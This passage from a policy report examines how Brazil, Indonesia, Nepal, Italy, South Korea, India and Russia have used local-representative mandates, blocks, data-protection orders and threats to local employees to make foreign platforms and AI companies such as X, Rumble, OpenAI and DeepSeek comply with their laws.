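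Moraes cancelled the order two days after it became public, before providers had fully carried it out. Telegram had appointed a lawyer as its representative, blocked the accounts and deleted a post by Bolsonaro, who was then president. It also promised to monitor the 100 most popular Brazilian channels daily for misinformation.

If Durov's account is true, this is the one case in which a local contact might have prevented the dispute. But the account is convenient for Telegram. Brazilian authorities had been trying to reach the company for months, and it found the right address quickly once it faced a suspension. In April 2023, another Brazilian court suspended Telegram for failing to hand over data on neo-Nazi groups. Telegram had a representative by then, so a lost email could not explain the failure. An appeals judge restored the service within days but left in place a fine of R$1 million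 a day.

Rumble's case began much like X's. The company had blocked Brazilian users in December 2023 rather than obey removal orders, and it returned in February 2025. Moraes quickly ordered it to block a new channel by dos Santos and threatened a fine of R$50,000 a day.

Moraes (2025), in *Petição 9.935*, describes the court's attempts to find someone who could answer for Rumble. Officials served the order on a lawyer who had acted for the company. His firm replied that it could represent Rumble in the proceedings but had no authority to receive orders as its legal representative. The lawyers resigned on 17 February. Two days later, Moraes gave Rumble 48 hours to name a representative with broad powers. Officials emailed that order to a company address but got no reply.

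Rumble's chief executive, Chris Pavlovski, wrote on X that the company would not comply. Rumble clearly knew about the dispute, so its lack of a local address mattered less than its refusal. On 21 February Moraes suspended the service on the same three conditions he had set for X, and in March the panel unanimously upheld his decision, according to MercoPress's *Brazil's STF upholds ban on Rumble* (2025).

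Almost a year later, Rumble got around the block by hiding its addresses behind another company's network. Anatel expected to have it offline again within days, according to The Star's *Brazil seeks to restore block of Rumble video app* (2026). In July 2026, Rumble and Donald Trump's media company were still suing Moraes in an American court, according to Lopez's *Trump Media and Rumble Refuse to Drop Their US Lawsuit* (2026). There seems to be no later report that Rumble has named a representative or that the court has lifted the suspension.

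Critics have questioned whether X and Rumble needed a representative. Moraes relied mainly on a section of Brazil's Civil Code about foreign companies that the government authorises to operate in the country. *How Brazil's X ban signals growing control over online free speech*, from the Reason Foundation, an American libertarian think tank, cites legal scholars who argue that the section does not cover every foreign company. It adds that other foreign platforms were operating in Brazil without a representative.

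The government has since set out this duty in a decree, published in the official gazette, the Diário Oficial da União (2026). It requires providers of internet applications to keep a seat and a legal representative in Brazil. The representative must be a company with the power to obey court orders, give authorities information about how the service works and pay the provider's fines. The requirement took effect in July 2026 and is probably broad enough to cover chatbots, though the data protection agency can set different rules for smaller providers. Because a decree can only implement existing laws, companies may argue that this one goes beyond them.

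### Registration in Indonesia and Nepal

Indonesia requires foreign online services to register with the government. Under a 2020 regulation, they must also name a contact person in the country, remove prohibited content within 24 hours (four in urgent cases), and give officials access to data for supervision and law enforcement.

As the deadline approached in July 2022, Google, Meta, Netflix and many others registered. On 30 July the government blocked several services that had not registered, including the games store Steam, the payment service PayPal, Yahoo and Epic Games. Gamers protested online, and freelancers could not reach the money in their PayPal accounts. The next day the government temporarily reopened PayPal so that they could withdraw their money.

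Steam's owner, Valve, registered within about three days of the block, and PayPal soon followed. Both companies had long known about the deadline they missed, so their speed after the block is good evidence that registration was a small burden and that the block ended the delay. It does not show how they later handled removal orders or requests for data. PayPal's brief return also shows the limits of such a block, since the government could not keep the service offline without cutting its own citizens off from their money.

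Nepal made a similar demand of far more services at once. Rules from 2023 required social media companies to register and to name a local contact and people to handle complaints and monitor compliance. In late August 2025 the government gave them seven days to comply. TikTok, Viber and a few smaller services had registered, but Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp, YouTube, X and many others had not. On 4 September the government ordered internet providers to block 26 platforms.

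Young people were already angry about corruption and the wealth that politicians' children displayed online. On 8 September they protested in Kathmandu and other cities, and security forces killed 19 people. The government lifted the block that night. Prime Minister K. P. Sharma Oli resigned the next day as crowds burned parliament and other government buildings. The violence killed more than 70 people in all.

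The block triggered these protests but was not their only cause, so a similar order might not bring down a more popular government. The effect of a block also depends heavily on which services it covers. Indonesia blocked a few services and left the main social networks online, while Nepal cut off nearly all of them together, including the apps that families use to talk to relatives working abroad. None of the largest platforms had registered when the block ended, so Nepal's government fell without getting the representatives it wanted.

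### Whether the representative or the restriction did the work

In the table, days run from the first restriction (for Telegram, from the order's publication) until the company registered or agreed to name a representative.

| Case | Users affected | Measure threatened or used | Days to designation | What else the company conceded | Cost to the state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook, Turkey, 2021 | Over 1 million a day | Fines; advertising ban threatened | Agreed one day before the ban | Duties to answer complaints and report | Little visible |
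| Twitter, Turkey, 2021 | Over 1 million a day | Fines and advertising ban; throttling threatened | 59 | Duties to answer complaints and report | Local firms lost a place to advertise |
| Telegram, Brazil, 2022 | Tens of millions | Block ordered, then cancelled | 2 | Blocked accounts, deleted a post, promised to monitor channels | Little visible |
| X, Brazil, 2024 | Over 20 million | Frozen assets, block | 22 | Blocked accounts, paid about R$28 million | Users lost the service for 39 days; friction with the United States |
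| Rumble, Brazil, from 2025 | No reliable figure | Block | None reported | Nothing reported | Repeated work to restore the block; lawsuit in the United States |
| Steam, Indonesia, 2022 | No reliable figure | Block | About 3 | Accepted removal and data duties on paper | Public anger |
| 26 platforms, Nepal, 2025 | About 13.5 million on Facebook alone | Block | None of the largest in 4 days | Nothing | Over 70 deaths; the government fell |

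X complied mainly because it had been taken offline in Brazil. It already had a representative, an office and a subsidiary there when it began to defy Moraes. After three weeks offline, it named a new representative and blocked the accounts in the same week. If having a representative had caused X to obey, the change should have come later, once the representative had started work. Similarly, Facebook and Twitter refused to appoint anyone in Turkey until they faced a greater loss than the fines.

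The duty to appoint a representative still helped the authorities in a smaller way, by giving courts an easily proven ground for a block and a clear condition for lifting it. But a court that wants to block a service can usually find other grounds. Brazilian judges suspended WhatsApp several times in 2015 and 2016 for withholding messages from investigators, even though its parent company, Facebook, had an office in São Paulo.

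X and Rumble offer the closest comparison. The same judge ordered both companies to block the same man, then suspended both on the same terms. X complied within 22 days, while Rumble still had not complied almost a year later, when Anatel was restoring the block. The most obvious difference is how much the Brazilian market was worth to each company. Brazil was one of X's largest markets, with more than 20 million users. Rumble had already left Brazil once, which showed that it could do without its income there. The decision rule at the start of this report would predict this outcome, because a block threatens a company only with the loss of its local profit.

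Rumble and X differed in more than market size. Rumble advertises itself as a platform that refuses to censor, so it might have lost customers in the United States if it had obeyed Moraes. Moraes could also put pressure on X through its sister company Starlink, while Rumble had no such company in Brazil. Rumble's dispute also began a month after Trump returned to office. He later cited Brazil's treatment of American platforms as one reason for tariffs and sanctions, many of which he has since withdrawn. X might have held out for longer if Moraes had blocked it in 2025.

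It is less clear that naming a representative changes a company's behaviour afterwards. Telegram and X both named one, and within about a year each was in trouble with a Brazilian court for withholding data. Both had obeyed the specific orders that led to their suspensions, so Brazil did get some substantive compliance, but in return for restored access. Turkey's 2022 amendments also suggest that representatives were not enough to make platforms obey, since lawmakers would otherwise have had less reason to extend throttling to disobedient platforms.

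A company's compliance in one country also doesn't reliably predict its behavior in another. When Brazil's prosecutor-general backed the block on X, he quoted a news report that Musk had complied "without complaint" with hundreds of removal orders from India and Turkey. X presumably had the same principles and much the same technology in all three countries. Musk's political sympathy for the people whose accounts Moraes wanted to block may partly explain why X resisted in Brazil, and a representative mandate can do little to change that sympathy.

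These cases are not a random sample, so the table does not show a success rate. Reporters pay more attention to large platforms and dramatic refusals than to companies that register quietly before a deadline, as hundreds did in Indonesia, or small ones that ignore the rules without consequence. Leaving out the quiet registrations makes mandates look less effective than they are, while leaving out the small companies makes them look more effective. Governments also choose whom to block. Brazil's courts moved against X, Telegram and Rumble after disputes over particular accounts, while other foreign services without a representative stayed online. The table is therefore most informative about popular social networks in open conflict with a government that is willing to block them.

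## Access orders against ChatGPT and DeepSeek

Italy and South Korea have restricted AI chatbots directly, using data protection law. Italy ordered OpenAI to stop handling Italians' data in March 2023 and gave DeepSeek a similar order in January 2025. South Korea persuaded DeepSeek to suspend downloads of its app the following month. When Italy acted, OpenAI had a representative in the EU and DeepSeek did not, but having a representative made no obvious difference in any of the three cases. How much each company wanted to operate in the market seems to have mattered more.

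### Italy's order against ChatGPT

On 20 March 2023 a software bug showed some ChatGPT users the titles of other people's conversations and may have exposed paying subscribers' names, email addresses and partial card details. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, investigated, and on 30 March it ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. According to its final decision, *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), the Garante had concerns besides the bug. It suspected that OpenAI had no legal basis for training models on personal data, told people too little about the practice and did nothing to check users' ages.

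OpenAI had no office in the EU at the time, only a representative. The Italian newspaper Il Foglio (2023) pointed out that this left the company exposed, because the authorities in all 27 member states could follow Italy's example without coordinating. The Garante addressed its order to OpenAI and relied on the company to comply. OpenAI blocked Italian users itself and immediately offered to cooperate, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory.

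On 11 April the Garante agreed to suspend the order if OpenAI met nine conditions, seven of them by the end of the month. On 28 April OpenAI reported that it had met those seven, and ChatGPT returned to Italy the same day, after about four weeks. By then the company had:

- published an explanation of how it trains models on personal data, with a link that people could read before signing up
- given European users a form for objecting to the use of their data or asking for its deletion
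- let users keep their conversations out of training
- named its "legitimate interests" as the legal basis for training
- started asking new users for their date of birth and turning away those under 13.

The Garante had required the objection form only for people connecting from Italy, but OpenAI offered it more widely. Still, these changes were fairly easy to make. OpenAI did not have to retrain or withdraw a model, and a child could pass the age check by typing a false date of birth. The company also had no reliable way to correct false statements about people, and told the Garante that it was still researching the problem.

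The two conditions that fell due after ChatGPT's return went less smoothly. The Garante wanted a publicity campaign on Italian radio, television, newspapers and the internet, with the content agreed in advance. OpenAI instead arranged a newspaper interview and bought space in two newspapers without consulting the Garante, which objected strongly. OpenAI also took until late September to choose an age verification supplier, whose methods included estimating age from a selfie. The company may have felt less pressure once it had its Italian users back, but these conditions were also harder to meet, so the delay is only weak evidence of that.

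### How an Irish subsidiary ended the Italian case

OpenAI had set up an Irish subsidiary on 24 March 2023, six days before the Italian order. Unlike a representative, a subsidiary could give the company a single lead regulator under the GDPR. Ireland's Data Protection Commission recognised the subsidiary as OpenAI's establishment on 15 February 2024, according to PPC Land (2026). The Garante had begun formal proceedings against OpenAI three weeks earlier and continued them after the recognition. In December 2024 it announced a €15 million fine and ordered a six-month publicity campaign.

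The Court of Rome suspended the fine in March 2025, on condition that OpenAI provide a guarantee for the full amount. On 18 March 2026 it annulled the fine and the campaign without considering whether OpenAI had violated the GDPR. Relying on a 2019 opinion of the European Data Protection Board, it held that a pending case must move to the new lead regulator if a company gains a main establishment before the final decision. The Garante therefore no longer had authority to fine OpenAI.

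The Garante had argued that it could keep a case about violations that ended before the subsidiary existed. The court answered that this would require examining the violations to decide which regulator had jurisdiction over them. Other European regulators had already sent their OpenAI files to the Irish regulator.

Italy thus had more power over OpenAI when the company had only a representative than after it opened a subsidiary in another member state. The EU as a whole may have gained, because Ireland now has a local company to pursue. But the judgment does not oblige Ireland to take up the Italian allegations, and Ireland's regulator can also struggle to collect fines. The campaign group noyb, quoted by PPC Land, says only 0.6% of the fines Ireland had imposed on major companies had been collected by September 2025. Courts were still hearing appeals against billions of euros in fines.

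### DeepSeek's reply to Italy

DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, and within days its app was the most popular in Apple's US App Store. On 28 January the Garante asked the company what personal data it collected, where the data came from, why and on what legal basis it used them, and whether it stored them in China. It also asked whether DeepSeek trained its models on personal data scraped from the web, according to *DeepSeek One Year Later* (Christakis and Raj, 2026), a review of how regulators responded to the company.

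DeepSeek had no representative, but the letter still reached it, and it answered the next day. It said that it had not entered the Italian market and did not plan to, that it had removed its app from Italian app stores, and that the GDPR did not apply to it.

On 30 January the Garante ordered DeepSeek to stop processing the data of people in Italy. *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025) lists the missing representative among the violations, along with an inadequate reply, a privacy policy only in English and the storage of data in China. The Garante had also found that Italians could no longer get the app from Apple's or Google's stores but could still reach the website. New users had trouble registering, which DeepSeek blamed on cyberattacks, but existing users could log in as usual.

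DeepSeek had therefore withdrawn the app itself before the order. Like the ChatGPT order, this one relied on the company to obey and did not tell internet providers to block anything, whereas Brazilian courts had ordered providers to block X. The Garante could threaten DeepSeek with fines and criminal penalties, but European regulators have failed to collect such fines from Clearview AI. The threat of losing the Italian market was also weak, because DeepSeek said it did not want that market. The order was still in force a year later.

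### A representative in Vienna

Other European regulators paid more attention to the missing representative. In February 2025, Luxembourg's authority, the CNPD, warned in *DeepSeek and data protection* that the lack of a representative created legal uncertainty for users. Eight German state regulators opened a joint review that month to find out whether DeepSeek had appointed one, according to heise online's *Data protection authorities initiate proceedings against DeepSeek*.

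On 21 May, Greece's data protection authority ordered DeepSeek to name a representative, and on 28 May the company reported that it had appointed Prighter, a firm in Vienna. The authority closed its investigation into DeepSeek the next day, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Hellenic Data Protection Authority closed investigation into DeepSeek Artificial Intelligence application*.

Christakis and Raj conclude that the duty to appoint a representative is a powerful enforcement lever because regulators can give a clear instruction and easily see whether the company has followed it. The duty worked quickly in Greece. But hiring a representation firm is one of the cheapest steps a regulator can require, and a dispute in Berlin suggests that the appointment led to little else.

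On 6 May, Berlin's data protection commissioner asked DeepSeek to withdraw its app from German stores, stop sending users' data to China, or meet the legal conditions for sending it. DeepSeek had done none of these by 27 June, a month after it appointed Prighter. That day the Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection (2025) reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content under Article 16 of the Digital Services Act. Platforms must review such a report but do not have to agree with it. Neither company removed the app, and Germans could still download it in January 2026.

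Apple and Google had some reason to hesitate. The commissioner argued that DeepSeek was breaking the GDPR's rules on transferring data to other countries. Christakis and Raj, citing the Board's guidelines, doubt that those rules apply when a foreign company collects data directly from its users. Even if they are right, DeepSeek would still have to keep the data secure and meet its other GDPR duties. But the commissioner had asked two app stores to settle a question on which lawyers disagree. Cross-Border Data Forum's *From Transfers to Takedowns* adds that such requests could make an app illegal in one EU country and acceptable in another. A binding order would have left the stores much less choice, since both have European subsidiaries with a lot to lose.

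### South Korea's suspension of downloads

South Korea's privacy regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission, emailed questions to DeepSeek on 31 January 2025, about two weeks after the app launched there. DeepSeek named a local agent on 10 February and admitted that it had not given enough thought to Korean law, according to The Asia Business Daily. The commission then recommended that DeepSeek suspend the service while it fixed the problems. DeepSeek agreed, and its app left Korean app stores on the evening of 15 February.

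The suspension stopped only new downloads. The Korea Times (2025) reports that people who already had the app could keep using it and that anyone could use the website. The commission believed this was the first time DeepSeek had voluntarily suspended its service anywhere, although the company had told Italy two weeks earlier that it had withdrawn its app there.

DeepSeek made most of the changes while downloads were suspended. The dates below come from Christakis and Raj.

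| What the commission found | What DeepSeek did | When |
|---|---|---|
| Users could not keep their prompts out of training | Added an opt-out | 17 March |
| The privacy policy was only in Chinese and English and left out required information | Submitted a Korean policy | 28 March |
| DeepSeek sent the text of prompts to Volcano, a subsidiary of TikTok's owner ByteDance, without consent | Blocked new transfers | 10 April |
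| DeepSeek banned children under 14 but did not check ages | Added an age check | During the inspection |

On 24 April the commission published its findings and recommended that DeepSeek delete the prompts it had already sent to Volcano. DeepSeek had ten days to accept the recommendations, which would then bind it like an order, and 60 days to report what it had done. Downloads resumed on 28 April, after a 72-day pause.

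Christakis and Raj write that DeepSeek accepted the recommendations, while The Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Resumes App Downloads in Korea After Two Months* describes the acceptance as partial. The commission planned at least two follow-up checks. It can test an opt-out or an age check from Seoul, but confirming that a company in China has deleted old prompts would be much harder.

The local agent's status is also a little unclear. DeepSeek had named an agent in February, but the April recommendations still included appointing a domestic representative, according to Radio Free Asia's *China’s DeepSeek transferred South Korean user info overseas* (2025). The commission may have wanted a more permanent arrangement.

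### Why DeepSeek cooperated with one regulator and not the other

| | ChatGPT in Italy | DeepSeek in Italy | DeepSeek in South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representative | In place before the order | None until four months after the order | Named five days before the suspension |
| Company's reply | Offered to cooperate | Denied that EU law applied | Admitted shortcomings |
| Time offline | About four weeks | Order still in force after a year, but website reachable when Italy issued it | 72 days, for new downloads only |
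| Changes secured | Privacy information, objection form, training opt-out, age question | European section added to the privacy policy two weeks later | Training opt-out, Korean privacy policy, age check, end to prompt transfers |

Both regulators contacted DeepSeek in the same week about the same product and many of the same problems. The cost of the changes does not explain why DeepSeek treated the two regulators so differently. By March it had built a training opt-out for Korean users, but Christakis and Raj found in January 2026 that it still did not clearly offer one to Europeans.

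They suggest three reasons. The first is the Korean commission's reputation for tough enforcement, which includes ordering the destruction of AI models trained on unlawfully obtained data. This is plausible but hard to test. The second is South Korea's rule on naming a local subsidiary as representative. That rule took effect only in October 2025, five months after downloads resumed, and DeepSeek does not appear to have had a Korean subsidiary to name.

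The third reason, that DeepSeek valued the Korean market more, has the most support. The commission's chairman said in March that the company had called the market important, according to The Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek intends to comply with domestic laws* (2025). DeepSeek had told Italy the opposite. Companies tend to flatter regulators they are negotiating with, but DeepSeek's conduct in each country matched what it had said there.

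The decision rule at the start of this report explains DeepSeek's behavior poorly. DeepSeek's chatbot was free, so losing users in Italy or South Korea would have cost it little immediate profit. The rule correctly predicts that DeepSeek would ignore Italy, but wrongly predicts that it would ignore South Korea too. DeepSeek must have cared about something the rule leaves out, such as future sales or its reputation. The rule fits OpenAI better, because OpenAI had started selling subscriptions two months before the Italian order and had 26 other national regulators to worry about.

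The regulators' methods may have mattered too. The Korean commission recommended a pause, did not restrict existing users and worked through a list of problems with the company. In Italy's ChatGPT case, the Garante set out nine conditions within two weeks of its order. It issued a "definitive" order against DeepSeek two days after its first questions and listed no steps that would lift it. DeepSeek's reply may have caused this difference, because it is hard to negotiate conditions with a company that denies the law applies to it. DeepSeek also had fewer than 200 employees, which may have been too few to deal with a dozen regulators at once.

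Naming a Korean agent looks like an early sign that DeepSeek had decided to cooperate, and probably did not cause the cooperation. The commission had already reached DeepSeek by email, and the company had answered Italy within a day without a representative.

### Downloaded weights and hosted copies

All these actions concerned DeepSeek's own app and website, which send users' questions to DeepSeek's servers in China. But DeepSeek also publishes R1's weights under a licence that lets almost anyone use them. If someone runs downloaded weights on a laptop, their questions stay on the laptop, and if they use a copy hosted by another company, their questions go to that company. DeepSeek receives nothing in either case, so neither an order to stop processing Italians' data nor delisting the app affects these copies.

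This gap matters less for privacy than it might seem, because many of the regulators' complaints, including the storage of data in China, were about the service and not the model. If a company in Milan runs R1 on its own servers, it becomes responsible for its users' data, and the Garante can easily identify and fine it. India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, similarly favoured hosting DeepSeek's model on Indian servers after security checks.

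Problems in the model itself are present in every copy of its weights. If a model readily helps people make weapons, or its developer trained it on unlawfully collected data, moving it to a server in Milan does not fix that. The AI Act's duties for the most capable general-purpose models mostly address such problems. To address them, a state would have to find each local host and order it to fix or remove its copy.

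Downloads of DeepSeek's models from the hosting platform Hugging Face rose by 960% in the nine months after R1's release, according to a US government evaluation that Christakis and Raj cite. They conclude that regulation had no discernible effect on the company's global growth. The figure counts worldwide downloads, not users, so it cannot show whether people in Italy switched from the app to the model weights. It does show that copies of the models spread quickly while regulators were focused on the app.

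App restrictions can also miss phones sold with the service already installed. Microsoft's researchers found that DeepSeek seems to come preloaded on some Chinese phones, including Huawei's. They estimate its market share at 56% in Belarus and 43% in Russia, but found low use in Europe and North America. Christakis and Raj partly credit Western regulators for the low use. Access orders probably explain little of the gap, because Germans could still download the app, and users in Belarus and Russia have less access to its American rivals.

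Governments have more control over their own computers. In February 2025 Australia told its agencies to remove all DeepSeek products from government systems and devices, a ban broad enough to cover downloaded weights. Belgium, Denmark's parliament and several American states also banned DeepSeek from official devices. They did not need the company's cooperation. Many of them feared that the Chinese government could obtain the data, and a local representative would not have reassured them about that.

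## Making local employees personally answerable

The measures described so far deprive a company of money, users or both. A state can also threaten the company's employees inside its borders. Requiring a company to have resident employees guarantees that the state will have someone to fine, arrest or prosecute over the company's conduct. India adopted a rule of this kind in February 2021. In July of that year, Russia passed a law requiring local offices, and in September its officials reportedly threatened to imprison Google employees over an opposition voting app.

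### India's three resident officers

India's rules cover social media companies with at least five million registered users in the country. Under the Government of India's *Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code) Rules, 2021* (2021), each company must appoint:

- a chief compliance officer, who must be a senior employee and is responsible for the company's compliance with the law
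- a contact person whom police and other agencies can reach at any hour
- a grievance officer, who handles users' complaints.

The compliance officer, contact person and grievance officer must all be resident employees, so a company cannot hire a law firm instead. MeitY's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* (2021), the Indian IT ministry's guide to the rules, allows the same person to be contact person and grievance officer, but the compliance officer cannot also be the contact person.

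The rules make only the compliance officer personally liable. If the officer fails to ensure that the company takes due care, for instance by removing a post within 36 hours of a government order, the officer is liable in any proceedings over that post. The rules entitle the company, but not the officer, to a hearing before being held liable. The prison term of up to seven years comes from an older provision, Section 69A of the Information Technology Act, which makes it a crime to disobey an order to block content. The 2021 rules gave the government a named senior person to threaten with that charge.

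A company that breaks the rules also loses its immunity under Section 79 of the Act, which normally protects it from liability for what its users post. For a platform with millions of posts a day, this could be far more expensive than a fine. In a reply recorded by the Rajya Sabha (2022), the upper house of India's parliament, the government admitted that the ministry does not track compliance on its own initiative and relies on users to report violations. India therefore probably has no official figure for the share of companies that have designated the required employees.

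### Twitter's appointments

Twitter missed the 26 May 2021 deadline. When it later named people, it described them as contingent workers. The Delhi High Court objected to this on 28 July and gave the company until 6 August as a "last opportunity", according to The Quint. Twitter then filled the three posts with two people. Gadgets 360 (2021) reports that both were employees with contracts starting on 4 August, 70 days after the duty began. On 10 August the government told the court that Twitter appeared to be complying, and the court said that the company's affidavit was "finally on record", according to Business Today's *Twitter in compliance with 2021 IT Rules, Centre tells Delhi HC* (2021).

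The court's deadline and the possible loss of immunity explain these appointments better than the officer's personal liability does. That liability could not have prompted them, because it applied to no one until Twitter filled the post. If anything, it gave candidates a reason to refuse the job and Twitter a reason to prefer temporary staff.

Having a compliance officer did not make Twitter obey the Indian government's blocking orders. The Karnataka High Court's *Writ Petition No. 13710 of 2022* (2023) lists ten orders from February 2021 to February 2022, covering 1,474 accounts and 175 tweets. The judge found that Twitter had not complied with some of the orders for more than a year, although it had a compliance officer for most of that time.

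Twitter complied faster when the government threatened its compliance officer. On 27 June 2022 the ministry warned that Twitter could lose its immunity and face criminal proceedings. The Wire reports that the warning extended to the officer and that Twitter had until 4 July to comply. On 2 July the company reported that it had carried out the remaining orders "under protest", and it sued the government three days later. Since the ministry threatened the company's immunity and the officer's freedom together, it is hard to know which threat mattered more.

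The government had made a similar threat before the rules existed. In early February 2021 it ordered Twitter to block hundreds of accounts that criticised its handling of farmers' protests. Twitter refused, then relented after the government threatened its local employees with prison, according to Scroll.in's *Centre cannot issue general orders to block social media accounts*. But the Karnataka judge said Twitter was not deterred even when the ministry cited the seven-year penalty on 2 February 2021. Both versions can be true if Twitter blocked some accounts and ignored other orders, but Twitter never told the court which orders it had obeyed or when. The 2021 threat seems to have won partial compliance for a while, and the government had to repeat it.

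### Russia's law and the Navalny app

Russia's law applies to foreign websites and apps with more than 500,000 daily users in the country. Their owners had to have a local office or company from 1 January 2022, according to Debevoise's *New Requirements for Localisation of Major Internet Companies in Russia* (2021). They also had to offer Russian users a contact form and open an account with Roskomnadzor, the internet regulator. Penalties include bans on advertising, on payments to the company and on its appearance in search results (EY, 2021). Roskomnadzor could also block the service.

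These penalties fall on the company, so the law as written is milder than India's. But an office needs staff, and staff can be arrested whether or not the law mentions them. The Washington Post, in an extract published by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Russia* (2022), described the law as requiring companies to keep employees in Russia, exposing them to punishment for their employers' actions.

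In November 2021 Roskomnadzor named 13 companies that had to comply, some of which already had Russian offices. None had fully complied by the end of the year. Apple became the first to do so on 4 February 2022, according to The Moscow Times (2022). Dave reported for Reuters that only Apple and Spotify had met all the requirements when Russia invaded Ukraine later that month. The messaging app Viber had met them by 28 February. Google, Meta, Twitter, TikTok, Zoom and the video app Likee had taken some of the steps, while Discord, Twitch, Telegram and Pinterest had taken none. The war cut short this test of the law, because Western governments then urged companies to resist Russia's demands.

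The removal of the Navalny app shows more clearly how Russian officials could put pressure on companies through their local staff. The app, made by allies of the jailed opposition leader Alexei Navalny, recommended candidates who might defeat the ruling party in the September 2021 parliamentary elections. Meduza (2021) reports that Roskomnadzor first told Apple and Google to disable access to the app on 19 August, then threatened them with massive fines on 16 September. Court bailiffs visited Google's Moscow office that week, and a senior lawmaker warned that the companies' staff could face criminal charges. Both companies removed the app on 17 September, the first day of voting.

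A person close to Google told Meyer (2021) that Russian officials had threatened to imprison the company's local employees (*Apple and Google’s removal of opposition voting app in Russia draws ire*). Sources told The New York Times that the officials had named particular people. According to Business Insider's *Putin's agents reportedly threatened a top Google executive in Moscow* (2022), The Washington Post later reported that Russian agents went to the executive's home and gave her 24 hours to get the voting app removed or go to prison. AppleInsider's *Russian agents threatened Apple and Google employees over protest vote apps* adds that Apple's executive received the same threat and that Google moved its executive to a hotel under an assumed name.

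These accounts rely on anonymous sources, and people close to Google have a reason to say that it was protecting its staff rather than its revenue. Russia could also have blocked both companies' services. But the companies had not obeyed the order for four weeks and gave in just as officials began targeting individual employees, which suggests that the threat of arrest persuaded them.

The duty to open an office was still more than three months away. Google and Apple had people in Moscow because they did business there, just as Twitter had staff in India before the 2021 rules. A mandate therefore adds most where a company would otherwise have no employees in the country. Even there, a state may not need a mandate. Telegram's voting bot disappeared during the same election, and its founder, Pavel Durov, said app developers like him had to follow Google and Apple's lead, according to The Moscow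 Times (2021).

Russia's success was short-lived. Google restored the app soon after the election, and Apple did so in 2022, according to The Hill's *Apple puts Putin opposition app back on Russia App Store* (2022). In March 2022 a Russian court froze Google's main bank account, and bailiffs then took the money. Google responded by offering to move its employees abroad, and most accepted, according to OODA Loop. Fortune (2022) reports that Google's Russian subsidiary turned to bankruptcy that May, while bailiffs pursued a fine of 7.2 billion roubles ($112 million). Russia had collected some money, but it no longer had Google employees to threaten, and Google's free services kept running.

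### The hostage objection

Jason Pielemeier of the Global Network Initiative, which promotes free expression online, calls these mandates "hostage-taking laws", according to Techdirt's *Governments Around The World Want To Require Local Employees Of Internet Firms*. He worries that governments can detain a platform's workers when the platform refuses an order. PEN America's *Russia Effectively Blackmailed Apple, Google Into Removing Voting App* makes the same complaint about Russia's threats in September 2021.

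The objection is strongest when the order itself is unlawful or repressive. A company can normally refuse such an order, appeal and risk a fine, but this is harder when a colleague will be jailed by the next day. The threat works equally well whether the order is to remove child abuse images or an opposition party's list of candidates. The employee threatened may also have had no say in the company's decision. WILMap (2021), a Stanford University project on internet liability, lists Brazil, Poland, India, Turkey, Vietnam and Pakistan as countries with such rules in force or under consideration.

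Supporters reply that someone must be answerable. The Indian ministry points out that many platforms are international organisations and that users need a way to reach them. A woman whose former partner posts intimate pictures of her, for example, needs someone who can get them removed within 24 hours, as India's rules require. According to Richter (2021), the stated aim of Russia's law is different: equal conditions for Russian and foreign companies. That is hard to take at face value after the Navalny affair, but the general point is fair, because the police can already reach the managers of a domestic company.

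The need for a local contact does not justify threatening that person with prison. India's grievance officer can answer a user's complaint without being criminally liable for the company's decisions. Germany's hate speech law also required platforms to name a representative, but critics worry less about it because they trust German authorities more. Defenders of personal liability therefore have to show that safeguards can prevent abuse in countries whose authorities have a weaker record.

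Courts gave Twitter some protection in India. It could dispute its appointments in open court and sue over the blocking orders without the government arresting anyone. The government also never prosecuted the company for its delay in obeying those orders. But the Karnataka court dismissed the lawsuit in June 2023 and ordered Twitter to pay 5 million rupees (about $61,000). It held that a foreign company cannot invoke India's constitutional right to free speech or argue on behalf of its users. It also treated Twitter's long delay in obeying the orders as a reason to rule against the company. A company that wants an Indian court to review an order would therefore be wise to obey it first, which makes the review much less useful when the order concerns an election or a protest.

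An official review committee helped Twitter more than the judge did. At a meeting on 30 June 2022, the company asked for the release of 11 blocked accounts, and the government released 10 the next day. Twitter presumably chose its best cases, so most of the other orders may have been better justified. Even so, the government stopped seeking to block those 10 accounts only after it was made to reconsider.

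Limiting personal liability to what the employee controls would help. An employee can fairly be held liable for lying to a regulator, destroying documents or hiding an order from headquarters. Corporate penalties can cover the rest. EU law already limits the liability of outside representatives largely to fines and compensation. In India, companies also faced the loss of immunity, a strong penalty, so the state may not have needed to threaten anyone with prison. A state with a small market has fewer alternatives to personal liability, because it struggles to collect fines and a block costs the company little.

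### What the threats secured

Making local employees personally answerable did get companies to do more than designate a representative. In India and Russia, companies removed content they had previously refused to remove. But someone at headquarters could carry out all these orders within hours, and officials could check the result by opening the app. There is no case here in which threatening an employee made a company redesign a product or permanently change how it operates.

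Companies can also move their people out of reach, which can make disobeying cheaper than complying. In the smaller market of the invented example, complying costs €5 million and the total threat is €2.75 million. Suppose the company would pay €3 million to spare an employee the risk of arrest. The threat rises to €5.75 million, and under the decision rule at the start of this report, the company complies. But if it can close its office for €1 million, closing and disobeying costs only €3.75 million, so it does that instead.

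The threat of personal penalties against local employees is as strong in a small market as in a large one, which makes it tempting for smaller states. But a company also loses the least by having no staff in a small market. Even in Brazil, one of its largest markets, X closed its office in 2024 after a judge threatened its representative with arrest.

### Local staff at an AI lab

India has already applied its compliance officer rule to an AI product. Users of X were asking its chatbot, Grok, to undress women in photographs, and on 2 January 2026 the IT ministry wrote to X's chief compliance officer in India, demanding a review of how Grok processes prompts, generates answers and handles images. The ministry wanted a report within 72 hours, including an account of the officer's own role, according to The Tribune's *MeitY writes to X over "misuse of Grok AI" for obscene content*. LiveLaw (2026)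 reports that the ministry also warned of serious penal consequences for X's officers.

According to DT Next, X first replied by describing its removal policies, and the ministry found the reply inadequate. Deccan Herald's *Grok AI obscene content* cites government sources who told the news agency PTI that X had blocked about 3,500 items and deleted more than 600 accounts by 11 January. X also promised not to allow obscene images in future. The ministry had asked for changes to an AI system, but the visible result was mostly the removal of posts and accounts. Grok did restrict image generation around the same time, but regulators in many countries were pressing X by then, so India's officer rule deserves little credit for that change.

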